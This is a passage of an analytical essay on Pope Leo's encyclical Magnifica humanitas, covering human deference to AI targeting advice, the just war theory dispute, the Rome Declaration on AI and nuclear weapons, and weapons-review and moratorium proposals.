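Rejecting Leo's conclusion does not require agreeing with Arkin that the number of lives saved settles the matter. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) accept Sparrow's premise that just war theory does not simply add up welfare, but still argue that it can be permissible for robots to kill. Oimann and Tollon (2024) think that people often talk past each other because they have different ideas of what responsibility is. If responsibility depends on how much control a person had, the commander of an unpredictable weapon may not be responsible for what it does. If it depends on whom a community holds to account, an army can make someone responsible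 by adopting a rule. Leo's emphasis on conscience puts him nearer the first view, so such a rule is unlikely to satisfy him.

### How far people defer to a machine

An army could try to meet Leo's objection by having a person approve every attack. Sparrow doubted that this would last, because a weapon that waits for approval may lose to one that does not. He also questioned the approval itself, because when a fighter pilot approves an attack on a plane that the display has marked as hostile, the software has already made much of the decision.

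*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how much people would defer to a robot in simulated drone strikes. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and they could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had told them that it could be wrong.

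In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants changed their answer in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% at first to 53.8% after the robot disagreed. In the second, with 423 people online, participants changed their answer in 67.3% of such cases, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, worse than tossing a coin. A chatty humanoid robot was only slightly more persuasive than a machine that gave its opinion in a text box.

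Future army officers did much better in the experiment by Kahn and colleagues. The researchers asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 young civilians in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their wings and tails, with seven or ten seconds for each. Participants then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. For only the rounds where the AI was wrong, the researchers estimated the rates at about 8% and 18%, after adjusting for other differences between the groups.

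They also found that the cadets in about 44% of rounds, and the civilians in about 45%, made the opposite mistake and ignored an AI that was right. These figures are hard to interpret because, judging by the number of rounds, they seem to include many in which the AI confirmed a correct answer and there was nothing to change.

The cadets had military training and did well at the task in practice, but it may matter more that they could check the picture against a guide in the easier rounds. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a symbol, and it can be reasonable to follow an adviser who seems competent when you can't check the advice. An analyst reading a list of suspected fighters often can't check either, because a photograph doesn't show whether a man belongs to an armed group.

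Experts also sometimes accept wrong advice from AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged tissue samples with AI help and abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. In 29, the AI's advice led them to correct a wrong judgement. Time pressure did not make the mistakes caused by wrong advice more common, but it made them larger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's errors if doing so took extra effort. An army could easily create this problem by letting analysts approve a target with one click but requiring a written explanation to reject one.

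Better software may also make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more mistakes of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. In combat, people have less time to notice the exception. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, a 2025 paper on pilots who supervise drones, gives the example of a civilian aircraft wrongly listed as a threat, an error that a busy pilot might overlook.

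These experiments dealt with facts, such as which side a plane belonged to. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, tested a moral judgement. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked with either a robot adviser or a human one. They then had to choose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. The adviser first recommended the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers. Thirty cadets (48%) changed their judgement. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 changed it again.

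The robot and the human adviser swayed almost exactly the same proportion of cadets on whether to sacrifice civilians, so the cadets were not especially weak against machines. It is still disturbing that a machine without a conscience could sway so many of them. Leo's objection has to be that the human adviser, unlike the robot, could have doubted the advice and would share the blame for it.

### Reviewing a thousand names

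Suppose a system flags 1,000 people as enemy fighters and is right about 900 of them. The table compares the results of two kinds of human review, assuming that reviewers never take a real fighter off the list.

| Review | Total time | Errors caught | Wrong names left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 hours | 0 | 100 |
| 20 seconds per name | 5.6 hours | 20 | 80 |
| 10 minutes per name | 167 hours | 70 | 30 |

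After the quick review, a person has approved everyone left on the list, but 80 of those 980 people are not fighters. The review has raised the list's accuracy from 90% to about 92%. The slow review raises it to about 97% by removing another 50 wrong names. It takes an extra 161 hours, or a little over three hours for each additional person spared. Ten analysts could finish the slow review in 17 hours each. That is not much time in most circumstances, though a commander who thinks the targets will move tonight may disagree.

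The 20-second check in this example matches what some Israeli officers said about the Lavender program in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such hurried checks were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If so, responsibility moves up the chain of command. A commander who accepts a list that is 90% right has accepted about 100 wrong names in every thousand before any analyst checks it.

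*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how people might lose control of AI, says that human intervention works only if the person has enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable way to stop the activity. The analyst with 20 seconds probably has none of these. The screen may show a score but not the reasons for it, and there is no time to look for other evidence. The analyst can reject a name but may have no authority to halt the programme, even after noticing that the system keeps confusing police officers with fighters.

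Applying the three parts of moral judgement in paragraph 198 gives a similar result. The analyst can exercise very little conscience in 20 seconds, and seeing a line in a list is a poor way to recognise anyone as a person. The analyst is formally responsible, having signed the approval, but *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) sensibly insists that responsibility must match a person's actual control and authority. By that standard, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever set the pace and the acceptable error rate.

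The system also influences what the analyst thinks about. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes how software can shift a person's attention and confidence even when that person makes the final decision. The analyst considers only the people on the list and starts from the suggestion that they are fighters. *Don't blame me* (2026) studied a stronger version of this, in which a simulated AI greyed out options it classed as unsafe and left people with six, four, two or one. Such restrictions can prevent accidents, but they weaken the link between the person's choice and the outcome, and in extreme cases the human overseer is there mainly to take the blame.

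Ten minutes per name is much better in every respect and gives an analyst a real chance to say no, but it does not make an attack lawful or right. Even if the system has correctly identified a man as a fighter, he may be wounded, trying to surrender, or at home with his children. Someone has to check for this close to the time of the attack, which could be days after the analyst approved his name.

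The example also shows a drawback of Leo's position. If engineers improved the software until it was right about 980 people in 1,000, an army could skip the review and be left with 20 wrong names, fewer than the 30 that remain after 167 hours of human work. Arkin would presumably prefer the better software, but Leo would forbid the attacks because nobody would have judged whether any of these people should die. An army could satisfy both by using the better software and keeping the slow review, as long as its analysts did not come to trust the software so much that they stopped checking the names.

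Control does not always require approving each action. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also mentions fixed limits on what a system may do, automated monitoring and tested procedures for responding to problems. With these safeguards, a naval officer could control an automatic gun well without approving any individual shot. If the gun fires only at missiles, Leo has little reason to object. If it also fires at crewed boats, the officer will have let it kill people nobody looked at first. Paragraph 198 seems to rule that out, so a treaty that required only human control could permit weapons the encyclical forbids.

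## The dispute over whether just war theory is outdated

Leo calls just war theory "outdated" in paragraph 192 of *Magnifica humanitas*, shortly before he forbids people to leave killing to machines. Cardinals, theologians and American politicians argued about that word for months. The argument matters for AI because several of Leo's limits on weapons look like rules from just war theory.

### The theory and its conditions

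Just war theory sets out when a government may go to war and what its soldiers may do during it. Just Security's *A Primer on Just War Theory and the Iran War* explains that Christian theologians began to develop the theory in late antiquity because they had to reckon with the New Testament's teachings against violence. Augustine, writing in the early fifth century as Rome was collapsing, thought that rulers sometimes had a duty to protect the innocent from an aggressor.

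The Holy See's *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, the official summary of Catholic belief, gives the modern version in paragraph 2309. A country may defend itself by military force only if it meets four conditions at the same time:

- The damage done by the aggressor is "lasting, grave, and certain".
- All other ways of stopping it have proved impractical or ineffective.
- There are "serious prospects of success".
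- Fighting will not cause evils worse than the one it is meant to remove. The power of modern weapons "weighs very heavily" here.

A small country invaded by a huge one might easily meet the first two conditions and fail the third. The Catechism leaves the assessment to the "prudential judgment" of those responsible for the common good, so in practice governments judge their own wars. Under its separate rules for conduct in war, soldiers must treat civilians, the wounded and prisoners humanely, and following orders does not excuse a crime.

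The Catechism's version of just war theory is already narrower than the medieval one, because all four of its conditions are about defence. The medieval theory also allowed rulers to go to war to punish a wrong or take back stolen land.

### What Leo wrote

In paragraph 192, Leo says that just war theory "is now outdated" and that it has "all too often been used to justify any kind of war". He makes one exception, for "the right to self-defense in the strictest sense".

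Leo presents this as something to "reaffirm". Winright (2026), in *Did Pope Leo actually reject just war theory?*, traces that word to paragraph 258 of Francis's 2020 encyclical *Fratelli tutti*. Francis wrote there that people today can hardly rely on criteria worked out "in earlier centuries" to call a war just. In a footnote, he went further and wrote that "we no longer uphold" Augustine's concept. Leo put this stronger claim in his main text.

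Lawler (2026), in *No, the just-war tradition is not 'outdated'*, was dismayed by paragraph 192 but acknowledges that Pius XII said something similar in 1948. Pius said the theory of war as "an apt and proportionate means of solving international conflicts" was out of date. His claim is more modest than Leo's, because a government can give up war as a way of settling border disputes and still defend itself when a neighbour invades.

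Leo gave a second reason on a flight to Spain on 6 June, telling reporters that the theory "comes from centuries past when we couldn't imagine the weapons" people now have (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2026). The Church could keep the theory and teach it better if the problem is his first reason, that governments misuse it, but if the problem is modern weapons, even an honest government will rarely be able to meet the theory's conditions.

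The second reason is also weaker than it sounds, because the Catechism already tells governments to take modern weapons into account. The argument applies much better to nuclear bombs than to AI, which can help an army hit one truck instead of destroying a whole street.

### What "outdated" might mean

Many people took the sentence literally. A Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2026) said that Leo had "repudiated" a teaching the Church had used since at least the fifth century. Word on Fire's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’ and the Just War Theory* describes him as departing from his own Augustinian tradition and from almost two thousand years of Church history. The Washington Stand objects that the theory was meant to make war harder to justify and was never a licence to fight.

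Some who read Leo this way were pleased. Hunter (2026), in *7 reasons to consider moving on from Just War Theory*, urges Catholics to take the pope's claim seriously. Cardinal Robert McElroy of Washington complained that the theory had often become "a very elastic set of criteria" that governments can easily manipulate, according to USCCB's *Cardinals describe candid discussions on war, synodality at Pope Leo's consistory* (2026). By September, McElroy (2026), in *With Pope Leo leading, peace teaching is eclipsing just war tradition*, saw tremendous progress towards putting peace-building and nonviolence at the centre of Catholic teaching.

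Winright, a moral theologian and former law enforcement officer who teaches in Ireland, thinks Leo rejects the misuse of just war theory but keeps its content. He points out that the Catechism's strict conditions for self-defence are the just war criteria, so a pope who keeps those conditions also keeps the criteria. Anna Rowlands, the theologian who spoke at the encyclical's launch, told an interviewer that the document "doesn't completely repudiate" the theory but places it in a wider set of criteria for building peace. The philosopher Gregory Reichberg, who writes on the ethics of war, thinks the first question is what the encyclical means by "war" (Katolsk.no (2026)). If the word covers only wars of choice, a country repelling an invasion is not waging war in that sense.

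Winright also borrows an argument from the American Jesuit John Courtney Murray, who said that the Ten Commandments do not lose their force because people break them. The comparison is slightly too favorable to just war theory. Because the theory permits war under certain conditions, governments can and do cite it to excuse their wars, a kind of abuse that is not possible with a flat prohibition like the commandment against killing.

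On a third reading, Leo still accepts self-defence but wants the Church to define it much more narrowly. This reading has the most official support, because Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, head of the Vatican's doctrine department, explained the paragraph this way to a meeting of cardinals in Rome on 26 June. He said that governments were using Catholic teaching to justify "the most unjust wars", and that legitimate defence did not extend to "so-called 'preemptive wars'", according to *Cardinal Fernández criticises Israel, Russia and the United States during consistory*. Eunews (2026) quotes him as saying that Israel's destruction of entire cities "cannot be considered a proportionate defensive action".

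Colsy (2026), in *Leaked consistory schedule drops debate on 'just war' theory*, had reported a week earlier that the programme included no dedicated session on the subject, but the cardinals discussed it anyway. Many of their working groups wanted to speak of a right to "proportionate defence" instead of just war, on the grounds that the Gospel does not impose itself by force. On his website The Underground Thomist, the philosopher J. Budziszewski replies that a just war aims at justice, not at spreading the Gospel, and asks whether the police should also stop using force against robbers and murderers. This is a good reply to that argument, but McElroy's worry about elastic criteria remains, because police officers answer to courts and governments at war mostly do not.

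Governments that stretch the term "just war" can do the same with its proposed replacement, "proportionate defence". Fernández complained that Russia and the United States always seem to claim some form of self-defence. *From aggression to response to aggression* (Kurian, 2026) reports that he told the cardinals the notion of legitimate defence itself needed clarifying. One of Kurian's Vatican sources suggested that the Church might eventually declare that there are no just wars, only legitimate defence as a lesser evil.

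Leo has not settled the matter. When he closed the meeting on 27 June, he did not mention just war by name but said that thinking about self-defence should be "further developed", with theological and pastoral rigour (National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV Closes Consistory With Appeal* (2026)). In November Cardinal Czerny told an audience in Sofia that the pope considers the theory obsolete, according to InfoVaticana's *Czerny, al presentar «Magnifica humanitas» en Bulgaria* (2026). The German social ethicist Manfred Spieker is critical of Leo's position. PCh24.pl's Polish report on Spieker's views, *Leon XIV odrzuca doktrynę wojny sprawiedliwej?* (2026), says in its headline that Leo brings the theory back in "by the back door".

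Spieker's critics would struggle to identify which part of just war theory Leo has abandoned. If he still permits force only as a last resort and a proportionate response to a grave attack, he has kept most of paragraph 2309 of the Catechism and dropped the name "just war". The clearest practical change is that a government can no longer claim his support for a preventive war, although the Catechism's requirement of "certain" damage already made such wars hard to defend.

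### The quarrel with the White House over Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, so just war theory was in the news well before Leo published the encyclical. Leo said that God is never on the side of people who "yesterday wielded the sword and today launch bombs". Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson answered by invoking the theory, though Winright complains that neither paid attention to its principles. He thinks Trump and Hegseth did not even pretend to follow them.

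Vance used Augustine to present the war as just, according to ArcaMax. The choice was pointed because Leo belongs to the Augustinian order. In April Vance also warned the pope to "be careful" when discussing theology (Ground News' *Pope Leo Says US-Israeli War Against Iran Not ‘Just War’*). Religion News Service reported that Trump called Leo "weak" on war in a social media post.

On the June flight, a reporter asked Leo about the disagreement with Vance. Dawn's *‘Criteria for a just war not present’ in US-Israel war on Iran* (2026) quotes him as answering, "In Iran, the criteria for a just war are not present." ArcaMax quotes him as saying "there is no just war there." In Dawn's version, he applies the theory's criteria less than two weeks after calling the theory outdated.

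That looks inconsistent, and supporters of the misuse reading can fairly cite it. But Leo may have been judging Vance by Vance's own standard, which he could do without accepting that standard himself.

The exchange also helps explain why Leo wanted to abandon the theory. As he saw it, an American vice president was quoting the founder of Leo's own tradition to defend bombing. The Washington Stand objected that the theory makes war harder to justify. That is how it is supposed to work, but Leo was reacting to how politicians were using it. Still, if he had kept the theory and said plainly that the Iran war failed its tests, he would have had much the same argument with Vance, and his dispute with his own theologians would have been less confused.

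### Whether the limits on AI need the theory

According to Catholic Moral Theology's *Is the Ethic Behind Just War Outdated?*, Reichberg, Winright and the philosopher Edward Feser all see just war criteria in the encyclical's treatment of AI. Leo objects to autonomous weapons partly because they make it harder to treat force as a last resort. He says target selection "must not confuse combatants and non-combatants". He also wants responses to aggression to be proportionate and people to stay personally responsible for killing.

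The protection of civilians does not depend on just war theory. International humanitarian law requires it of both sides, and Just Security's primer notes that just war doctrine is a moral tradition separate from that law. A programmer who builds a targeting system for an unjust war must still make sure it can distinguish a school from a barracks. Personal responsibility does not depend on the theory either. Leo bases it on the nature of moral judgement, and courts can try people for war crimes without applying just war theory.

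The idea of a last resort is different, because it makes sense only if force is sometimes acceptable, which strict pacifists deny. If Leo had abandoned the whole theory and put nothing in its place, his complaint that AI makes war too easy to start would need another basis. His exception for self-defence provides one, which is a good reason to prefer either of the milder readings of paragraph 192.

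Proportionality has two meanings, and AI makes it important to distinguish them. In humanitarian law, the test applies to each attack, while the Catechism's fourth condition compares the evils of the whole war with the evil it is meant to stop. Suppose a system recommends 1,000 strikes, each expected to kill two civilians and each aimed at a target valuable enough to make that lawful. Every strike passes the first test, but together they are expected to kill 2,000 civilians. If the war is about a disputed border post, it fails the second test, and better software would not change that. This is perhaps the most useful way to understand Leo's statement that no algorithm can make war morally acceptable.

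The condition that damage be "certain" matters too, because armies want AI to predict what their enemies will do. In an invented example, a program watches 1,000 military build-ups, 10 of which will lead to an attack. It raises the alarm for 9 of those 10, but also for 5% of the 990 harmless ones, or about 50, so only 9 of its 59 alarms are real. A government that struck first at every alarm would start a needless war about 85% of the time, even though the program's makers could truthfully say it catches 90% of attacks. Real attacks are rare enough that even a good program would raise mostly false alarms. Both Fernández's rejection of preventive wars and the Catechism would rule out such strikes.

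### Ukraine and the need for AI in self-defence

A country under attack, such as Ukraine, may need AI to survive. Russia invaded Ukraine, so Ukraine has a strong claim to self-defence even in the strictest sense. Leo also spoke about Ukraine on the June flight, shortly after Vladimir Putin refused a meeting. A defender cannot be expected to exhaust peaceful means if the aggressor will not talk. Winright says his students from Ukraine, Nigeria and other countries at war think there is, sadly, still a place for just war theory.

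AI guidance offers Ukraine a large military benefit. At the midpoints of the ranges Bondar reports for drone hit rates, Ukraine would need about 670 drones to make 100 hits without AI guidance and about 130 with it. This difference matters a great deal to a country with fewer people and less money than its enemy. The Catechism also requires a just defence to have "serious prospects of success", so if these drones give Ukraine such prospects, giving them up could make its defence impermissible.

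Leo can accept most of this, because his rule on lethal decisions allows drones whose pilots choose the targets, and automatic guns that shoot down uncrewed drones heading for an apartment block. Under that rule, Ukraine could not send out drones to find and kill Russian soldiers autonomously, even where jamming prevents contact with a pilot.

The right to self-defence does not entitle a country to use any weapon it likes. The Catechism states that the outbreak of war does not make everything permissible between the two sides. Even a country facing defeat may not use poison gas. Leo could add that an exemption for self-defence would soon make the rule useless, because almost every government at war, including Russia's, claims to be defending itself.

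This argument works better for a treaty than for a country acting alone. If both armies gave up weapons that choose their own human targets, Ukraine would lose something but would also be safer, whereas giving them up alone would put its soldiers at greater risk. The comparison with gas is also imperfect, because many people would see a drone that reliably hit only soldiers as more humane than artillery. People who share Leo's view of what a decision to kill must be can still accept that risk, but others will reasonably ask why the victim of an invasion should bear it first.

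The stricter reading could also rule out foreign help, since "self-defense in the strictest sense" could exclude countries that are not themselves under attack. Fernández accused the European Union of imposing sanctions on one country and sending "financial aid and weapons to another" while ignoring worse invasions elsewhere. Eunews took the second country to be Israel, though Ukraine seems to fit his words better. Fernández was objecting to inconsistency and did not say that arming a victim is wrong.

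In his message for the 2000 World Day of Peace, John Paul II wrote that when civilians risk being overcome by an unjust aggressor and other efforts have failed, it is "legitimate and even obligatory" to take measures to "disarm the aggressor". Winright cites this to show that "disarm", a verb Leo often uses, has not always meant giving up force. He hoped that a future World Day of Peace message would develop an approach combining nonviolence with just war criteria. The August announcement of the 2027 theme does not mention just war theory.

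## Politics as preventive responsibility, July and August 2026

"Preventive" is an awkward word for a peace theme because governments also use it for wars they start to stop a possible future attack. In the 2027 subtitle, it describes the responsibility of politics, presumably to prevent the harm that "armed" technology could do. The August press release does not define the phrase, so any account of its meaning is an interpretation based on other texts.

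### What the phrase probably means

The closest texts are in *Magnifica humanitas*. In paragraphs 106 and 107, Leo wants a political system that takes responsibility for how fast society adopts AI and can slow that adoption. Paragraph 195 deals with preventing conflicts. Paragraph 209 discusses the duties of researchers, so he does not leave everything to politicians. Together these passages suggest that people in public office must act against harm they can foresee from a technology while they still have a choice, and must not leave the decision to companies, generals or competitive pressure.

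Robert Sparrow and his critics were mostly arguing about whom to blame after a killing, which is a different kind of responsibility from the preventive kind. Suppose a defence minister buys targeting software that nobody has tested on pictures of crowded streets. If an army later uses it and bombs a wedding, the relatives will ask who was responsible. On the preventive reading, the minister failed by buying the software, even if it never harms anyone.

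Francis (2018) presented politics as a form of service in *Good politics at the service of peace*, his World Day of Peace message for 1 January 2019. He warned that politics can become an instrument of oppression when the people who practise it forget this. He condemned corruption and the denial of rights. He also quoted the "beatitudes of the politician" by the Vietnamese cardinal François-Xavier Nguyễn Văn Thuận, which bless politicians who work for the common good instead of their own interest, know how to listen, and are not afraid.

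Most of this is about character, while the 2027 subtitle is about timing, and an honest and brave minister can still act too late. The 2019 message comes closer to the new theme when Francis describes political office as a constant challenge to protect a country's people and create the conditions for a just future. Pete Hegseth could cite the duty to protect a country's people in support of his race to build military AI, so anyone who invokes preventive responsibility has to say whose safety counts. Leo addresses his appeal to the whole international community, which suggests that he would include people in rival countries.

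The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas worked out a similar idea in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He thought technology had given people power over future generations, whom older ethics had mostly ignored. His basic rule was to act so that the effects of one's actions are compatible with the continuation of genuine human life. Because nobody can predict those effects reliably, he added that people should give bad forecasts more weight than good ones when the stakes are high enough. His two models of responsibility were the parent and the statesman. There is no evidence that Leo had Jonas in mind.

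Jonas's rule about forecasts is most useful when only one of the choices could end in disaster. A government may fear losing a war if it holds back on military AI, and an accident or a massacre if it goes ahead, so both choices come with a bad forecast. Jonas also doubted that democracies would accept the sacrifices he thought necessary, and critics accused him of sympathy for authoritarian rule. Leo could not adopt this part of Jonas's thinking, because he wants the public to take part in decisions about AI.

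### How commentators received the theme

The theme attracted little comment, most of it about the first half. Crux's *Pope’s 2027 Peace Day message to focus on ‘disarming technology’* (2026) quotes the encyclical, where Leo calls disarming AI "ecological in the deepest sense" because AI is now part of humanity's common home. In her report, Mares did draw attention to the moral responsibility of political leaders, but she did not discuss what made it preventive.

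The fullest commentary was Ammon News' *Pope chooses to ‘disarm’ technology as the theme of World Peace Day* (2026), written for Jordanian readers by Lubna Hanna Ammari, a specialist in educational technology. Ammari welcomed the theme as an ethical and political idea that does not reject innovation. She argued that governments should regulate, companies should answer for their systems, and universities should teach students to use AI and to question what it tells them. She also hoped that Arab countries investing heavily in AI would judge their success by people's wellbeing. These proposals are sensible, but they spread responsibility across nearly everyone, while the subtitle assigns it to politics. They also don't address the hard question of what a government should give up, and when.

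### The Rome Declaration

Ammari connected the theme to a meeting held four weeks before the announcement. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War met in the papal gardens at Castel Gandolfo on 14 and 15 July and signed a declaration at Rome's city hall on 16 July. More than 200 people took part. According to Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* (2026), they included 30 Nobel laureates and laureate organisations, former heads of state, and 20 leading figures in AI, some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

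Accounts differ on who was responsible for the meeting. Peace and Health Blog's *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026) credits International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, the doctors' group that won the 1985 Nobel Peace Prize, together with an existing laureates' assembly on nuclear war. Taboada and Torres Fonseca (2026), in *Nobel Prize winners sign the Rome Declaration*, name the Domus Communis Foundation as the main organiser. Its chairman is Cardinal Silvano Tomasi, who had argued against autonomous weapons in Geneva as an archbishop. Both accounts may be right if one group proposed the meeting and another ran it.

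The participants worked on the text in closed meetings and working groups, according to ANU's *Professor Toni Erskine speaks at Global Nobel Laureates Assembly*. The final declaration includes a sentence about "an equally dangerous AI race" that was already in the organisers' preparatory material, as quoted by Clarke (2026) in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*.

It is also unclear who signed. The original text, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), says "Adopted by the participants" but does not list names. Interaksyon's *Echoing Pope Leo XIV, experts sign Rome declaration* (2026) reports that more than 200 people signed, while ANU reports that the laureates in attendance did. ANU's account is probably more reliable, because Erskine, an ANU professor of international relations, was at the ceremony. If it is right, most of the AI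 company staff at the meeting did not sign.

The declaration contains six principles. Its main demands on AI are these:

- Developers should publish the principles that guide their models and be liable if the models do not follow them.
- Nobody should start "fully-automated recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems repeatedly improve themselves without human involvement, unless people can monitor and halt it.
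- Governments, companies and international organisations should make possible a "coordinated slowdown" of the most advanced AI development, using verification and outside testing.
- An automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and a treaty should prohibit the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems.

The participants want negotiations to eliminate all nuclear weapons by an agreed date. Until then, they ask nuclear-armed states to lower alert levels, give leaders more time to decide, and move away from launch-on-warning, the practice of firing missiles before the enemy's have landed.

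The demands about self-improvement and a slowdown go beyond the encyclical. Häggström and Transformer had both complained that Leo ignored the danger of AI escaping human control. The assembly held a session on that subject, according to *Nobel laureates, experts discuss nuclear war and AI at Borgo Laudato Si* (de Carvalho, 2026). The assembly's participants raised the danger in a document that also praises *Magnifica humanitas*.

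The treaty demand is weaker than some reports suggest. Mares's *Nobel laureates call pope's encyclical a 'clarion call'* describes a treaty that would ban AI from nuclear launch systems, but the participants asked only for a ban on "reckless" integration and did not define the word. A state could argue that its software for ranking radar warnings by how likely they are to be real is not reckless and is therefore allowed.

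A more surprising gap is that none of the declaration's six principles deals with autonomous weapons outside nuclear systems, although its title, as given in *Nobel Laureates sign Rome Declaration on Nuclear Weapons and AI* (Castellano Lubov, 2026), mentions "Nuclear and Autonomous Weapons". Speakers did discuss these weapons. According to IPS's *From Castel Gandolfo to Campidoglio* (2026), Agnès Callamard, who heads Amnesty International, called the idea of machines deciding to kill "repugnant" and warned that one operator might soon supervise hundreds of drones. The omission is odd because Tomasi played such a large part in the meeting.

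The declaration has no legal force, and hosting the meeting did not make it Church teaching. Its wording also varies slightly between copies. The one in The Elders' *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) lacks a phrase about strengthening "strategic stability", a term governments often use when defending nuclear deterrence.

In the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), Nikita Gryazin called the declaration a useful starting point but thought its value would depend on what governments and companies did next. He argued that AI needs different measures from warheads because it is already used throughout intelligence analysis, military planning and cyber operations. A treaty would take years, so he wanted states to begin with hotlines for AI incidents, advance notice of exercises with autonomous systems, and regular reviews of nuclear safeguards. The United States and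 China had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Gryazin wanted them to spell out what that required. At a minimum, he thought, leaders should know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge it, and have the authority and time to disregard it. This is a much better test than "reckless" because officials could check their own procedures against it.

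Ruth Mitchell, who chairs the board of the doctors' group, went further. She told Peace and Health Blog that AI's integration into nuclear systems "cannot be reversed", so the weapons themselves must be abolished. Abolition may be the safest outcome, but nuclear-armed states have resisted it for decades, and Gryazin's measures could reduce the danger while the weapons remain.

In *The pope, AI and nuclear war*, Djinis asked why a pope was leading these discussions and not the world's politicians, a question the theme's subtitle raises. The theologian Charles Camosy replied that few other people had the credibility to do it. He also pointed out that leading AI companies had begun calling for a slowdown, though he called this "correlation rather than proof of causation". On 29 July more than 1,300 AI developers and company leaders also asked politicians to act first, by calling on the US government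 to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. Clarke fairly calls their request vague.

### Weapons reviews and moratoria

Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already makes one form of prevention a legal duty. A state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews weapons under its own rules.

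Each state reviews its own weapons and does not have to disclose the results. The duty to review also works best for weapons that stay the same, such as rifles. A drone's recognition software may change completely within months of passing review if engineers retrain it on new images.

The testing alone is a large job. Reviewers need about 3,000 independent trials without a mistake to be 95% confident that the software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one less than once in 1,000 times. A system with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass that many only 5% of the time. If reviewers see one mistake, they need about 4,700 trials in total. An army that updates the software every month would have to repeat the trials each time, unless it could show that the update did not affect recognition. The result also holds only for conditions like those in the trials, so 3,000 successes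 in a desert would be weak evidence that the software works in a snowy city. Hegseth wants to field new models within 30 days of their release, which leaves little time for such testing.

Reviewers also need to examine the people who will use the system. Emelia Probasco, who once operated the US Navy's Aegis missile-defence system, told the July assembly that a human in the process is not automatically a failsafe. In her remarks, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, she said that meaningful control takes training, certification, regular exercises and engineers who work alongside military units, and that a state unwilling to pay for these "has already delegated the decision to the machine". She also thinks AI could improve military decisions, for instance if output from several models prompted tired officers to question their assumptions. A good review would assess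 whether a system is likely to take over officers' decisions or improve them.

The Holy See has repeatedly requested a moratorium on autonomous weapons, a pause while states work out permanent rules. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union paused nuclear testing in late 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States soon followed, but in 1963 the three countries signed a treaty banning all tests except those underground. The pause may have helped them see such a treaty as possible. A moratorium on autonomous weapons would be harder to verify, because distant instruments could detect a large nuclear explosion but nobody can detect from abroad that a drone has picked its own target.

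### The ban on blinding lasers

Tomasi's favourite precedent was the ban on blinding laser weapons, which states adopted in October 1995 as a protocol to the CCW. It forbids using lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, or transferring them to anyone, but it does not forbid researching or building them. Armies may keep lasers that measure distances or guide bombs, as long as they take feasible precautions against blinding people. The protocol does not cover blindness that such lasers cause incidentally.

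States reached agreement before any army had used these weapons widely, though the United States had been developing lasers that could damage eyes and a Chinese manufacturer was offering one for sale. Sweden and Switzerland had raised the issue in the 1980s. The ICRC then spent years bringing together doctors, lawyers and military experts to establish what the weapons would do to people. The US government resisted a ban at first, but changed its policy shortly before the final negotiations.

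Several things made this easier than a ban on autonomous weapons would be. The injury was horrible and easy to understand, and officers could picture their own soldiers coming home blind. The weapon had a narrow purpose, so diplomats could define it without restricting the lasers armies relied on. Most importantly, armies could easily give it up because they had other ways of stopping enemy soldiers. The protocol has no inspectors but has held up fairly well, probably because few governments saw much to gain by cheating.

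AI gives governments much more reason to cheat. Armies want it for many purposes, and AI-guided drones have already proved useful in Ukraine. Autonomous weapons are also harder to define. A drone that waits for a pilot to choose a target may differ from one that chooses for itself only in a software setting. A commander could switch off the approval step hours after an inspector had found it switched on. Secure records of each attack might reveal this later, but armies would be reluctant to show them to an enemy.

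Diplomats banned lasers for one purpose and required precautions for other uses, and that approach is still useful. States could similarly ban weapons that choose human targets by themselves, and set rules on testing, time and training for software that only proposes targets. This would not solve the problem of checking compliance, but states would not have to define AI or ask armies to give up the software they use to read maps.

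### Whether to make rules early

The best argument against early rules is that lawmakers do not yet know what they are regulating. They may ban something that would have saved lives, or write a definition that engineers can get around within a year. The British scholar David Collingridge described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Nobody knows what harm a technology will do while it is new and easy to change, and by the time the harm is obvious, too many people depend on it for it to be changed easily.

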